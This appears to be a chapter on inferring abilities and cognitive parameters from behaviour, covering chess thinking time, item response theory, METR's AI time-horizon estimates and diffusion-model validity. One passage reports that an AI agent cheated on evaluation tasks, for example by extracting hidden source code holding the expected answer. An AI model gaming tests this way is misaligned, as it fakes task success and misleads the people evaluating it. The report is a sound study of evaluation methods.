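Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, measured how much thinking could pay off in over 12 million games. For each position, a chess program searched to depth 1 and to depth 15. The benefit of computation is

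$$\Delta U = U(m_{15}) - U(m_1),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_{15}$ are the best moves at each depth and $U$ is the chance of winning after a move, as judged by the deeper search. If the shallow search takes a pawn and leaves a 35% chance of winning, while the deeper search finds a defence that leaves 60%, the benefit is 0.25. If both choose the same move, the benefit is zero.

As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, players' average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. Stronger players adjusted their time to the benefit more closely, though the difference was modest.

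Players can't know how much thinking will help until they have done it, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit, which treats the value of each move as uncertain until the player has thought about it. Suppose two moves each look like a 50% chance of winning, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Working out which move is better raises the chance of winning by 5.6 percentage points on average. If one move looks like 50% and the other 20%, the average gain is only about 0.1 percentage points, because thinking would hardly ever change the choice. Expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Players also spent longer on close decisions even when their first choice turned out to be right.

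Thinking also has a drawback, since a player who runs out of time loses. Russek and colleagues estimated this drawback from how the chance of winning fell as players used up their clocks. A player who weighed it correctly would think longer when the benefit of thinking was greater, but each further increase in benefit would add less time. They found this pattern, but acknowledge that it doesn't prove players weigh the drawback, because response times in many tasks grow in a similar way with the number or difficulty of the options. The time left on the clock also affected real players less than it should have.

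An observer therefore can't infer depth from thinking time alone. If Amy's positions were harder than Rich's, she would spend longer on them even if the two had identical habits. The observer has to compare players on positions where thinking has similar benefits and they have similar time left. Speed also matters, because someone who checks ten continuations a second for four seconds checks as many as someone who checks four a second for ten seconds. In the four-in-a-row sessions, players got faster with practice while their estimated depth increased, so an observer with only the times might have concluded that they were searching less.

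Thinking time is more useful as a check on a model fitted to moves. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated each player's parameters from moves, added a rule that stops the search once the choice is unlikely to change, and used the size of the resulting search to predict response times. The predicted and actual times had an average correlation of 0.35. In a separate experiment that tracked ten players' eye movements, the squares the model's search visited correlated at 0.54 with those the players looked at. Neither correlation is high, but a model that matched people's moves without resembling their search would be unlikely to predict response times or eye movements.

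### When better judgement looks like deeper search

In four-in-a-row, three pieces in a row with both ends open win the game, because the opponent can block only one end. Amy doesn't know this, but she looks three moves ahead and sees her move, the block and her winning reply. Rich looks only one move ahead but has learned to value the pattern. Both make the same move, so an observer who assumes that everyone judges positions as Amy does will conclude that Rich looks three moves ahead too.

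In general, moves alone would never determine a player's search depth if the evaluation could take any form. Let $V_0(s)$ be a player's immediate evaluation of a position $s$, and let $V_2(s)$ be the value that results from searching two moves beyond it. A player who looks one move ahead and judges the result by $V_2$ will always choose the same move as one who looks three moves ahead and judges by $V_0$. This resembles Anderson's argument about mental images, in which a change in the representation offsets a change in the process.

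Van Opheusden and colleagues avoid this by allowing only a few patterns in the evaluation. In simulations, their fitting method didn't confuse depth with the weights of those patterns. They concede that people may use patterns the model lacks. Growing reliance on such a pattern could then look like deeper planning. They think this is unlikely to explain their main result, because the link between skill and depth held in several alternative versions of the model.

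The planning model does appear to lack something. In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) trained neural networks to predict moves in nearly 11 million games of four-in-a-row. On average, the best network gave each human move a probability about 35% higher than the planning model did. Kuperwajs and colleagues used the differences to find what the model was missing, and added a bias in the opening, a mechanism for overlooked moves and some new patterns. One extension, called defensive weighting, closed about a tenth of the gap.

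The network predicts moves better than a model that searches, even though it goes straight from the board to a set of probabilities with no explicit search. Predicting moves well is therefore weak evidence about whether people search. Evidence that they do has to come from elsewhere, such as response times, eye movements and the effects of time pressure.

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether experts mainly recognise patterns or mainly look further ahead. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) discusses the four-in-a-row study as a contribution to that debate. Russek and colleagues mention an argument that links the two abilities: experts search deeper because they recognise larger patterns, which would let them treat several pieces as one. If so, an accurate estimate of a player's depth could rise because the player had learned more patterns.

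The same confusion could affect measures of thinking time. Russek and colleagues used a chess program's depth-1 choice to represent a player who doesn't stop to think, but even at depth 1 the program evaluates positions with a trained neural network. If its depth-1 choices are closer to strong players' first impressions than to weak players', strong players' thinking times would match the program's measure of the benefit of thinking better. The researchers repeated the analysis with a model trained to imitate weaker players and got consistent results, which makes this explanation less likely.

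An experimenter can also try to change one ability without the other. Under time pressure in four-in-a-row, estimated depth fell but the quality of the pattern weights didn't change significantly, as we would expect if the two estimates measure different things. Changing the rules would test whether pattern quality can fall while depth stays the same. If players needed five in a row to win, three with both ends open would no longer be decisive. Amy could discover this by searching, but Rich would keep making the pattern until he learned that it no longer worked.

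## Task success: ability, difficulty and the rate of failure

In many tests, the observer has only a list of the tasks each agent passed and failed, with no record of moves or thinking times. A raw score depends on both the agent's ability and the difficulty of the tasks. If Amy solves 15 of 20 easy puzzles and Rich solves 10 of 20 hard ones, Rich may still be the better solver.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, estimates ability and difficulty together. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, each agent has an ability $\theta$ and each task has a difficulty $b$. The agent succeeds with probability

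$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 75% of the time if its ability is 1.1 higher than the difficulty, and 90% of the time if its ability is 2.2 higher.

Suppose Amy's ability is 1.1 higher than Rich's. Her odds of success are then three times his on every puzzle. If she solves a puzzle 90% of the time, he should solve it 75% of the time. If she solves a harder one 50% of the time, he should solve it 25% of the time. If he solves the harder one 40% of the time instead, the model is wrong, and a single ability for each person isn't enough.

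Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Researchers therefore choose the zero by convention, for example by setting the average difficulty to 0, and an ability of 2 is not twice an ability of 1. The unit is also a convention. Some versions of the model multiply $\theta - b$ by a slope, and doubling every ability and difficulty while halving the slope leaves the predictions unchanged, just as doubling an agent's rewards while halving the inverse temperature did.

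### Two mechanisms with the same success rate

An accurate estimate of ability predicts how often an agent will succeed, but it doesn't explain why the agent fails. Suppose each puzzle has several steps, and one uncorrected mistake makes the answer wrong. Amy makes a mistake on 20% of steps and never notices. Rich makes a mistake on 40% of steps, but he notices and corrects half of his mistakes. Both end up with 80% of steps right, so they solve the same share of puzzles of any given length, such as 51% of three-step puzzles and 33% of five-step puzzles.

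No list of passes and failures on these puzzles could distinguish Amy from Rich. But if the experimenter stops them from changing an entered answer, Amy will solve 51% of the three-step puzzles and Rich will solve 22%.

A record of how the agent worked can also help. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read transcripts of failed attempts by AI agents, which are language models with tools that let them act on a computer. In 12 of 31 failures, a version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work. The later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, but gave up too early in 16. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its failures were on harder ones.

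### Ability measured in human time

Kwa and colleagues work at METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. They gave AI agents 170 tasks, most of them in software. One of the shortest was to pick out a certain kind of file by its name, which takes a person three seconds. A much longer one was to make a piece of trading software run faster, which takes eight hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and averaged the successful times, using the geometric mean. Each agent attempted each task about eight times. For each agent, they then fitted the curve

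$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task and $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve. The agent succeeds half the time when $t = h$, so $h$ is called its 50% time horizon.

This is the item response formula with a slope of $\beta$, an ability of $\ln h$ and a difficulty of $\ln t$. The usual methods estimate each task's difficulty from the agents' results, whereas METR bases it on how long the task takes people, which gives ability a unit that people understand. An agent with a horizon of 60 minutes has an even chance of succeeding at tasks that take a person an hour. As METR (2026) points out, the horizon isn't the length of time the agent can work by itself.

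If a task's difficulty is measured by how long people take to complete it, the result depends on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

Equal steps in human time may also not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated the difficulty of 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Raising a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Curves that allowed for the flat stretch predicted held-out results better on all twelve of the paper's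 measures.

The fitted curve gives a horizon for any success rate. The 80% horizon, for example, is

$$h_{80} = h \left(\tfrac14\right)^{1/\beta},$$

which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when $\beta = 1$ and a sixteenth when $\beta = 0.5$. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that both horizons come from the same curve, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. It depends on the assumed shape of the curve as well as on the data.

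### A constant rate of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a mechanism that could produce such curves. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time. Its success rate is then

$$P = 2^{-t/h},$$

so the horizon $h$ is a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks should succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

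A constant failure rate would arise if a task were a chain of steps and the agent had to get every step right. Ord took the good fit as a sign that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. But Amy and Rich also fail at a constant rate per step, and Rich corrects half his mistakes. So an agent can fail at a constant rate and still recover from many of its mistakes, as long as its chance of recovering is the same at every step.

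Under the model, the 80% horizon should be $\ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.322$ times the 50% horizon. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% horizon was 15 minutes and its 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the prediction, given the noise.

A later Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.5, fits a constant failure rate much less well. Its 50% horizon on METR's original tasks was 289 minutes, according to METR (2026). A constant rate would put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. On 27-minute tasks, the agent would fail 6% of the time at a constant rate, compared with 20% on the fitted curve.

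This ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is weaker evidence against a constant failure rate than it looks. The confidence interval for the 50% horizon runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Until March 2026, METR's fitting method also penalised steep curves by mistake. METR (2026) explains that this lowered 80% horizons in general and raised the 50% horizons of strong systems. Both errors make the ratio too small.

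Most of the discrepancy disappears when the data are fitted differently. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted the data for the original tasks with a different procedure, using only tasks that an agent had attempted at least twice. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was 132 minutes, and the slope of the curve implies an 80% horizon of 33 minutes, compared with the 42 minutes that a constant failure rate would predict.

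Results for many systems are more informative than those for one. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026 after another researcher fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

$$P = e^{-(t/s)^k},$$

where $s$ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if $k = 1$, falls with time if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. The estimates were below 1 for every AI system and mostly near 0.6, which would put the 80% horizon at 0.15 of the 50% horizon. For people, $k$ was about 0.37. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on.

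The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that the 99% horizon is twenty times shorter under the Weibull. The existing data therefore can't provide a useful estimate of the 99% horizon.

### Easy and hard tasks mixed together

The curves could be flatter because the failure rate differs between tasks, even if it stays constant during each one, so they don't show that the rate falls during a task. For example, 30% of the tasks at each length might be hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and 70% might be easy, with a half-life of 10 hours.

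| Human time | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 39% | 97% | 80% |
| 289 minutes | 0% | 72% | 50% |

This agent has the same two horizons that METR published for Opus 4.5. Its overall success rate drops quickly at first, as it stops succeeding on the hard tasks, and then slowly, because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy ones. A single failure rate fitted to the combined curve would fall from about 1.1% per minute at the start to 0.2% after 100 minutes, although the rate doesn't fall for either kind of task. Averaging the practice curves of fast and slow learners had the same effect.

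Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proved more generally that whenever the 80% horizon on METR's curve is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates could have produced the curve. A mixture of tasks with rising failure rates could also have produced it, if the tasks differ enough in difficulty. Measuring the curve more precisely therefore wouldn't show whether the failure rate falls during a task.

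AI agents also sometimes fail tasks that take a person only a few seconds, and METR's formula can fit these failures only by flattening the whole curve. To show the effect, METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6, the successor to Opus 4.5, so that the agent passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the agent's record had only improved.

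Errors in the human times probably have a similar effect. Where METR has no successful human attempt, a researcher estimates the time, and about one in five of these estimates is off by more than a factor of four. If some tasks labelled as 30 minutes really take two hours, an agent will fail more "30-minute" tasks than it would if the labels were correct.

### What repeated runs add

An agent that passes half of all one-hour tasks may have an even chance of passing each one, or it may always pass the same half and always fail the rest. Running the agent several times on each task would distinguish these cases.

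METR's data include repeated attempts at the same task. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if an agent's chance of success depended only on how long a task takes people, and its attempts were independent, it would pass every attempt or fail every attempt on about 60% of tasks. The actual figure was 83%. Tasks that take people equally long therefore seem to differ a lot in how hard they are for a given agent, as the mixture explanation requires.

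Zhao used repeated attempts to study the failure rate. If an agent fails at a constant rate on some task, its chance of succeeding twice in a row equals its chance of succeeding once on a task twice as long. This also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the proportions are the same at every length. In the example above, the agent succeeds twice on 36% of the 289-minute tasks and once on 36% of the 578-minute tasks.

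If the failure rate falls during a task, the chance of succeeding at two tasks of the same length should equal the chance of succeeding at one task more than twice as long, or less than twice as long if the rate rises. For Opus 4.5 on the original tasks, the matching task was about 1.4 times as long, with an interval from 1.15 to 1.74. The five strongest systems tested on those tasks all gave similar results. Zhao's analysis therefore suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, whereas Ord had concluded from the combined curve that it falls.

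Zhao also describes how Merlet Echavarría used the same data to estimate horizons for succeeding four times out of four. A constant failure rate would make these horizons a quarter as long as the ordinary ones. On average they were a little over two-fifths as long, which again suggests a rising rate.

The evidence from METR's newer set of 228 tasks is mixed. In the main analysis, nine of the ten strongest systems had intervals that indicated a rising rate. When Zhao kept only the tasks with measured human times, none of them did. We expect measured times to be more accurate than estimated ones, so this counts against the finding, although using fewer tasks also widens the intervals.

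The method assumes that repeated attempts are independent. If a server fault spoils several attempts at once, their outcomes will match more often, and the failure rate will wrongly appear to rise. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis with attempts from different batches, and the results for the original tasks still held. The work is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, so it needs independent checking.

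A further assumption is that long tasks differ from short ones only in length. If they are also harder in other ways, Zhao's result may mean only that difficulty for AI agents grows faster than the time a task takes humans. To test this, an experimenter could cut the same task off at several points and run each version many times. They could also insert a mistake partway through and see whether the agent corrects it, which would distinguish an agent like Rich from one like Amy.

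### How scoring changes the estimate

All these analyses start from a list of passes and failures, so their results depend on what counts as a pass. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The table shows the model's 50% horizon under different treatments of such attempts.

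| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. They differ because each rule for scoring cheating effectively measures something different. Counting cheating as failure treats an agent that could have solved the task honestly as if it couldn't, while counting it as success measures the ability to pass by any means.

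Discarding the attempts in which the agent cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding those attempts removes failures and makes the estimated horizon too long. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Fixing the loopholes and running the tasks again would be a better test of what the agent can do honestly, though the agent might find new loopholes.

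### One ability or several

A time horizon summarises an agent's ability as a single number, which may hide large differences between kinds of task. In METR's results, for example, Opus 4.5 passed four machine-learning research tasks on 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed them on 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. All four were among the tasks METR had made public. Leaving out the public tasks reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to just over 7, whereas most other systems' horizons changed by 5 to 10%.

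Opus 4.6 might have seen the public tasks in training, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them. METR thinks that the model is especially good at optimisation, which these tasks involve. If so, its overall time horizon overestimates its horizon on most software tasks and underestimates it on optimisation tasks.

To estimate a profile of abilities, an observer can give each agent several abilities and each task a weight for each of them. With two abilities, the model becomes

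$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - b)}},$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the task's weights. This requires more data, since the observer has to estimate the weights as well as the abilities, and the tasks have to vary in which abilities they need.

The results also don't determine what the two abilities are. Suppose Amy's ability is 2 with words and 0 with numbers. An observer could instead describe her by the average of the two, 1, and the difference between them, 2. If the tasks' weights are changed to match, both descriptions predict the same results on every task. Similarly, a linear system's behaviour doesn't determine the coordinates of its internal variables. To measure "ability with words", the observer has to decide beforehand which tasks depend on words alone.

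## Testing whether a fitted parameter means what its name says

An observer who fits the diffusion model to Amy's responses and reports that her caution is 0.08 is making three claims. The first is that the model reproduces her choices and response times. The second is that only values close to 0.08 are consistent with the data. The third is that the parameter measures caution, meaning that it depends only on how much evidence Amy requires before responding.

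A model can predict behaviour well even if a fitted parameter doesn't measure what it is named after. For example, one model predicted students' answers to online exercises well, but its fitted forgetting rates closely followed how hard the topics were. Recovering parameters from simulated agents can't test the name, because those agents are built to follow the model. The observer needs to test real agents, using a change whose effect on them is already known.

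### Changing one thing at a time

The usual test is for selective influence, meaning that a change in the task should change the matching parameter and no other. The experiment with blurred pictures assumed this. Making the peas harder to find should lower Amy's drift rate without changing her boundary separation or non-decision time. Asking her to be careful should only increase her boundary separation. The test fails if the matching parameter doesn't change, or if others change with it.

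*Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* (Arnold, Bröder and Bayen, 2014) describes a test of this kind that Voss and colleagues published in 2004. People judged whether a patch contained more orange or more blue. Harder patches lowered the drift rate, asking for accuracy widened the boundaries, and having to press both keys with one finger lengthened the non-decision time. Each change therefore affected the parameter it was meant to change, but asking for accuracy also lengthened the non-decision time, and the one-finger rule also changed the starting point and one of the drift rates.

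Arnold and colleagues ran similar tests on memory. In one, 28 people studied pictures, some once and some twice, and then picked them out from a longer series. Seeing a picture twice should raise its drift rate, and it did, from 0.05 to 0.14. But the estimated starting point rose too. On a scale from 0 (the "new" boundary) to 1 (the "seen" boundary), it was 0.41 for new pictures, 0.49 for pictures seen once and 0.56 for pictures seen twice.

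The fitted difference in starting point between the kinds of picture can't be a real effect. The starting point is set before the picture appears, and the pictures came in random order, so nobody could have known which kind was next. A higher drift rate and a starting point nearer the "seen" boundary both make "seen" responses faster and more frequent. The fitting procedure probably divided one effect between the two parameters.

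The remedy is to hold constant any parameter that the task can't have changed. When Arnold and colleagues let only the drift rate differ between the kinds of picture, the model fitted more than four times as well as when they let only the starting point differ. The model did not fit at all when only the boundaries or only the non-decision time could differ.

### Seventeen teams and fourteen data sets

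These experimenters knew what they had changed, and analysts who know the right answer may adjust their analysis until they get it. In *The Quality of Response Time Data Inference*, Gilles Dutilh and colleagues guarded against this by giving their data to 17 teams of specialists who didn't know what had changed.

Twenty students watched clouds of moving dots and judged whether the overall motion was to the left or the right. Each completed 18 blocks of 156 trials. The experimenters manipulated three things:

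- Difficulty: 20% of the dots moved together on easy trials and 10% on hard ones. The two kinds came in random order within each block.
- Caution: in some blocks, a message appeared after any response slower than 0.8 seconds. In others, a message appeared after every error.
- Bias: in some blocks, one direction was twice as common as the other, and the participants knew which.

Dutilh and colleagues assembled 14 data sets from these trials, each with two conditions that differed in none, some or all of these three respects. For each data set, teams had to say whether ease, caution, bias and non-decision time were higher in one condition, higher in the other, or the same in both. Each team therefore gave 56 answers. None of the manipulations was meant to affect non-decision time.

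"No difference" was the right answer to 29 of the 56 questions, so a team that always gave it would have scored 52%. The teams averaged 71%. The simple diffusion model in the table omits variation between trials.

| Method | Teams | Correct | Missed a difference | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple diffusion model | 5 | 74% | 6% | 19% |
| Full diffusion model | 5 | 73% | 9% | 17% |
| Linear ballistic accumulator | 5 | 66% | 20% | 9% |
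| No fitted model | 2 | 74% | 16% | 10% |

The remaining answers got the direction of a difference wrong. The percentages are shares of all 56 answers, which makes false alarms look rarer than they were. When there was no difference, the teams using the simple diffusion model reported one about 37% of the time.

Simple methods did as well as complex ones. The best score, 84%, came from EZ2, an extension of the EZ formulas that allows for bias. One team fitted no model, relied largely on accuracy and median response times, and scored 77%, which equalled the best score with the full diffusion model. But the team could draw on years of experience with the models, so its result doesn't show that an observer can do without them. Like van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues, Dutilh and colleagues expect the complex models to do better in experiments with more conditions.

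Each of the 17 teams used a different procedure. The choice of model clearly affected the answers. Teams that used the same kind of model tended to agree, but teams that used the simple diffusion model agreed with teams that used the linear ballistic accumulator only 62% of the time on average. Dutilh and colleagues found no consistent effect of how a team estimated the parameters or decided that a difference was real, but such effects would be hard to isolate with only one team per procedure.

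Two of the teams that used the linear ballistic accumulator assumed that each data set contained only one difference unless the evidence for more was extremely strong. They missed a difference in 29% and 30% of their answers, compared with an average of 14% for the other three. Some of the misses in the table therefore come from this decision rule rather than from the model.

Most teams also found no bias in three data sets where the official answers listed one, and they were probably right. Those answers recorded what the experimenters had done, which isn't always what changed in the participants. In all three data sets, the biased condition came from blocks that stressed accuracy. Participants favoured the more common direction when they were hurrying, but their responses in the accuracy blocks showed no such preference.

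### What an instruction to be careful changes

The same doubt applies to caution. When caution differed between conditions, teams using the diffusion model also tended to report a longer non-decision time in the more cautious condition, while teams using the linear ballistic accumulator tended to report that the task was easier there. Both count as false alarms if the instruction changes only caution. But careful people may also check which key they are about to press, or concentrate harder on the dots. Dutilh and colleagues therefore rescored the teams' answers under each of these assumptions.

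| What the accuracy instruction is assumed to raise | Simple diffusion | Full diffusion | Linear ballistic accumulator | No fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution only | 74% | 73% | 66% | 74% |
| Caution and ease | 78% | 77% | 76% | 84% |
| Caution and non-decision time | 83% | 78% | 56% | 66% |

The ranking of the methods depends on the assumption. To evaluate the models, we need to know how the instruction affects people, but most of what we know about that comes from fitting the models.

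Dutilh and colleagues suggest that the second row may be closest to the truth, because every method does well there. That row leaves out three data sets in which ease and caution changed in opposite directions. On the other eleven, the average score under the original assumption was 75%. The new average is 85% according to the article's text, but the teams' individual scores average about 78%, so the improvement is weak evidence for that suggestion.

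Another experiment by Arnold and colleagues suggests a different conclusion. Sixty people studied a list of words and then tried to recognise them. Half were reprimanded for every error, and the other half for every response that took longer than a second. Three programs for fitting the diffusion model produced different estimates from the results. The table shows these estimates for the hurried group, then for the careful one.

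| Program | Boundary separation | Drift rate | Non-decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast-dm | 0.09, 0.17 | 0.17, 0.09 (new words only) | 0.54 s, 0.67 s |
| DMAT | 0.09, 0.21 | No clear difference | 0.55 s, 0.72 s |
| EZ | 0.08, 0.17 | 0.08, 0.05 | No clear difference |

All three found a large difference in boundary separation, and it was the largest effect in each case. But two also found a lower drift rate in the careful group, as if trying to be accurate had made people's memories worse.

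This follows from the EZ formulas. The careful group took nearly twice as long as the other group (1,312 milliseconds against 683) but got only slightly more right (70% against 66%). The log odds of a correct response, $va/s^2$, rose by a factor of about 1.3 while the boundary separation $a$ roughly doubled, so the drift rate $v$ had to fall by about 40%. Perhaps the careful group waited longer without remembering anything more. The model assumes that evidence keeps arriving at the same rate, so it can only represent such waiting as a lower drift rate.

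Smith and Lilburn suspected that the model was also at fault in the blinded study, because evidence from moving dots builds up gradually. They refitted the complete data. With the standard model, a version in which the instruction changed drift rate or non-decision time as well as caution had a better BIC for 14 of the 20 participants. So splitting the data into small sets wasn't the only cause of the false alarms.

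The table compares the standard model's estimates with those from a model in which evidence strengthens gradually. The second model fitted better with the same number of free parameters.

| | Standard model: speed, accuracy | Gradual evidence: speed, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-decision time | 254 ms, 270 ms | 183 ms, 180 ms |
| Drift rate, hard trials | 0.153, 0.174 | 0.234, 0.256 |
| Drift rate, easy trials | 0.272, 0.316 | 0.393, 0.434 |

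The difference in non-decision time almost disappeared, so in this task it was probably a product of the wrong model. But drift rates were still about 10% higher under the accuracy instruction. Smith and Lilburn tried another version, in which hurrying increases noise unrelated to the dots. It fitted 14 participants' data better, but a difference in drift rate remained across the group. People may extract better evidence when they are trying to be accurate. If so, the instruction did not test boundary separation alone, and a model that showed only a change in caution would have been wrong.

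### Does the parameter belong to the agent or to the task?

Even if boundary separation measures caution, it may describe only how Amy approached one task on one afternoon. To find out whether a parameter is a lasting property of a person, researchers test the same people twice and compare the estimates. The parameter's retest reliability is a measure of how well they agree, where 1 means perfect agreement.

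The main diffusion parameters are fairly stable when people are retested. In *Retest reliability of the parameters of the Ratcliff diffusion model*, Lerche and Voss (2016) tested 105 people on word recognition tasks and 128 on a priming task, and found test-retest correlations above 0.70 for drift rate and boundary separation in every task.

Parameters of learning and reward have lower test-retest reliability. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, most parameters had a reliability below 0.5. The lowest figure was 0.04, but removing the most influential data points raised it to 0.40, so a single reliability figure can be unstable. *Test-Retest Reliability of Two Computationally-Characterised Affective Bias Tasks* reports that fitted parameters were generally less reliable than simple summaries of the same behaviour, such as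 the proportion of each response.

Some of this instability comes from error in the estimates rather than change in the people. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* reports an average reliability of 0.43 when separate estimates from the two sessions were compared, and 0.64 when both sessions were fitted with one model that estimated the correlation directly and so allowed for error in each estimate. In one of the tasks, though, three of the four parameters had a reliability of zero by either method.

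Low reliability hides real relationships. Suppose people's learning rates have a true correlation of 0.5 with their anxiety. If the reliability is 0.43 for the learning rate and 0.9 for the anxiety questionnaire, the expected correlation between the measurements is

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.43 \times 0.9} \approx 0.31.$$

A study would need about 79 people to have an 80% chance of detecting this, compared with 29 if both measurements were perfect.

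A model can pass the other checks and still give unstable parameter estimates. *Reward-specific learning parameters change across normative adolescent development* reports mostly good parameter recovery and simulated data that matched the real data well. But the estimates correlated at only 0.11 to 0.48 between the first three rounds of testing. The participants were young people tested about nine months apart, so some of them had probably changed between rounds.

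Practice can shift every participant's parameter estimates in the same direction. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, participants' estimated sensitivity to reward and punishment almost tripled between the first session and a second one three days later, while their learning rate for rewards fell. If everyone's sensitivity had exactly tripled, the ranking of participants would have stayed the same and the retest correlation would have been perfect, so anyone interpreting the values themselves also has to compare the averages. The opposite changes also suggest that sensitivity and learning rate may have traded off in the fitting, as learning rate and inverse temperature do.

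High reliability doesn't show that a parameter measures what its name says. If Amy always presses keys slowly and this raises her fitted caution parameter, she will look cautious every time.

A lasting trait should also show up in other conditions and tasks. For the 20 participants in the blinded study, Smith and Lilburn found a correlation of 0.95 between drift rates on easy and hard trials, so people who did well on easy trials also did well on hard ones. But boundary separation under the speed instructions had a correlation of only 0.07 with boundary separation under the accuracy instructions. With so few people, the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.5. Still, there is no sign in these data that some people are generally more cautious than others, even within one session of one task.

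Learning rates may also vary because people adapt them to the task. A rate of 0.1 suits a slot machine whose payouts never change, because it averages over many plays, while a rate closer to 0.5 suits a machine that often switches between good and bad. If people do adapt, the fitted rate reflects the machine as much as the person, and someone who learns fast in one task may not in another. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) make the general point in the title of *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*. An observer should measure a learning rate in at least two tasks before calling it a trait, and otherwise report the task along with the number.

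### Comparing predictions with behaviour

In a predictive check, the observer simulates behaviour from the fitted parameters and compares it with the real behaviour. Averages are usually too easy to match, so the comparison should include details such as the fastest errors. In the blinded study's speed blocks, the fastest tenth of errors took less than 330 milliseconds, while the fastest tenth of correct responses took up to 383. The standard diffusion model did not easily produce errors that fast, even with a starting point that varied between trials. The model with gradual evidence produced them more easily, because its total is mostly noise early in a trial.

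Such a misfit can lead to a false conclusion about a different parameter. Smith and Lilburn simulated agents with fixed boundaries and gradually strengthening evidence, then fitted models that assumed constant evidence. When nothing in these models varied between trials, those with falling boundaries always fitted better than those with fixed boundaries. An observer would have wrongly concluded that the agents settled for less evidence as time passed. Letting non-decision time vary by about 200 milliseconds between trials tended to reverse the result.

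It is harder for a model to predict a condition that the observer left out of the fit. In the blinded study, participants got 85% of easy trials and 75% of hard ones right under the speed instruction, and 95% of easy trials under the accuracy instruction. The log odds are 1.73, 1.10 and 2.94. If difficulty changes only $v$ and the instruction changes only $a$, the log odds for hard trials under the accuracy instruction should be

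$$1.10 \times \frac{2.94}{1.73} \approx 1.87,$$

or 87% correct. The real figure was 86%.

This success is not very impressive, because adding the same ten percentage points to the hard trials would have given 85%, which is just as close. The prediction would also be the same if the accuracy instruction raised drift rates by 10% on both easy and hard trials, so it can't show that only caution changed. Response times are more informative. Wider boundaries should delay hard decisions more than easy ones, whereas a longer non-decision time should delay both equally. The accuracy instruction slowed hard trials by 230 milliseconds and easy ones by 140, so it can't have changed non-decision time alone.

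Measurements from outside the model can test a parameter's meaning more directly. In Smith and Lilburn's fits, the evidence reached 97% of its full strength after 400 milliseconds. This is close to the figure of about 450 milliseconds that Watamaniuk and Sekuler found by varying how long people saw moving dots. The two methods have little in common, so their agreement supports the interpretation of the parameter. However, another study using brief displays put the figure at around a second.

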